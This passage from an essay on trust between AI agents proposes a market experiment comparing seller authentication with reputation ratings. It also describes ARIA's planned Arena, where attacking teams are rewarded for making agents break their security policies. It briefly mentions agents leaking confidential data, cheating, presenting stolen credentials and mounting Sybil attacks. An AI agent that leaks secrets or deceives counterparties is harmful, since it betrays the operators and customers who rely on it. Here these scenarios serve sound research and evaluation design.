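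Ratings also need to affect sales, so buyers should have too little money to buy everything. New buyers should arrive every round, because returning buyers would remember the sellers and build up records of their own. In half of the runs, sellers should be able to change their names for free. Some sellers should have honest operators but faulty models that sometimes make poor products by mistake, because the threat of a lawsuit may do little to prevent such mistakes. Some sellers should present stolen or invented credentials, to test whether buyers check them.

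If verified sellers without a record sold as few fakes as verified sellers with a record, authentication would be enough in that market. If ratings further reduced the number of fakes sold, the case for a track record would be stronger. Comparing runs where sellers could freely change their names with runs where they couldn't would also show how much ratings depend on authentication.

Five runs per group would be far too few. In the original market with ratings only, the number of fakes had a standard deviation of 21.5 between runs. An experiment needs about 16σ²/*d*² runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups with standard deviation σ. For a difference of ten fakes, that is 74 runs per group, or nearly 300 for all four. Varying the chance of recovery or the cost of a new name would require more.

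### ARIA's Arena

A more realistic test site, originally planned for 2026, is due to open in early 2027. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is spending nearly £50 million on a programme to help agents deal with each other securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the programme's centrepiece, the Arena, as a physical space where agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them.

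The Arena is mainly meant to measure whether agents can be useful and secure at the same time. Under ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), each agent would receive a task and a set of security policies, such as not leaking certain data, and the organisers would score it on both. An agent that refused to talk to anyone would leak nothing but would score badly on its task. The attacking teams would score only by making other agents break their policies.

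To detect leaks, the organisers could give each translation agent a price list with slightly different invented prices and see whose version turned up elsewhere. They would find out about leaks that customers never noticed, and could compare each agent's ratings with how well it kept secrets.

The teams would also have real prize money at stake. In March 2026, ARIA tentatively planned to award £250,000 per quarter and a grand prize of £1 million per season. A rule that took prize money from a team whose agent cheated would model an accountable operator better than a sentence in a prompt does. The organisers will also have to deal with false identities themselves, because the same document lists Sybil attacks on the leaderboard as a threat to the competition.

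The Arena's current description doesn't include a comparison of authentication with reputation, and a competition won't provide one unless it is designed to. Teams that choose to build up a reputation may also be the most skilled, so their success wouldn't show that reputation caused it. The organisers would have to randomly choose which agents have verified operators and which have visible records. They would also need many separate runs, and a single economy in one building provides only one at a time.

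Short online contests would suit this better. Under the March plan, outsiders could propose new challenges and anyone could use the results, including transcripts. ARIA's *Programme Thesis* (2026) adds that the organisers may repeat challenges to get statistically significant results. Researchers could therefore propose the four-group market as a challenge, though ARIA would decide whether to run it.
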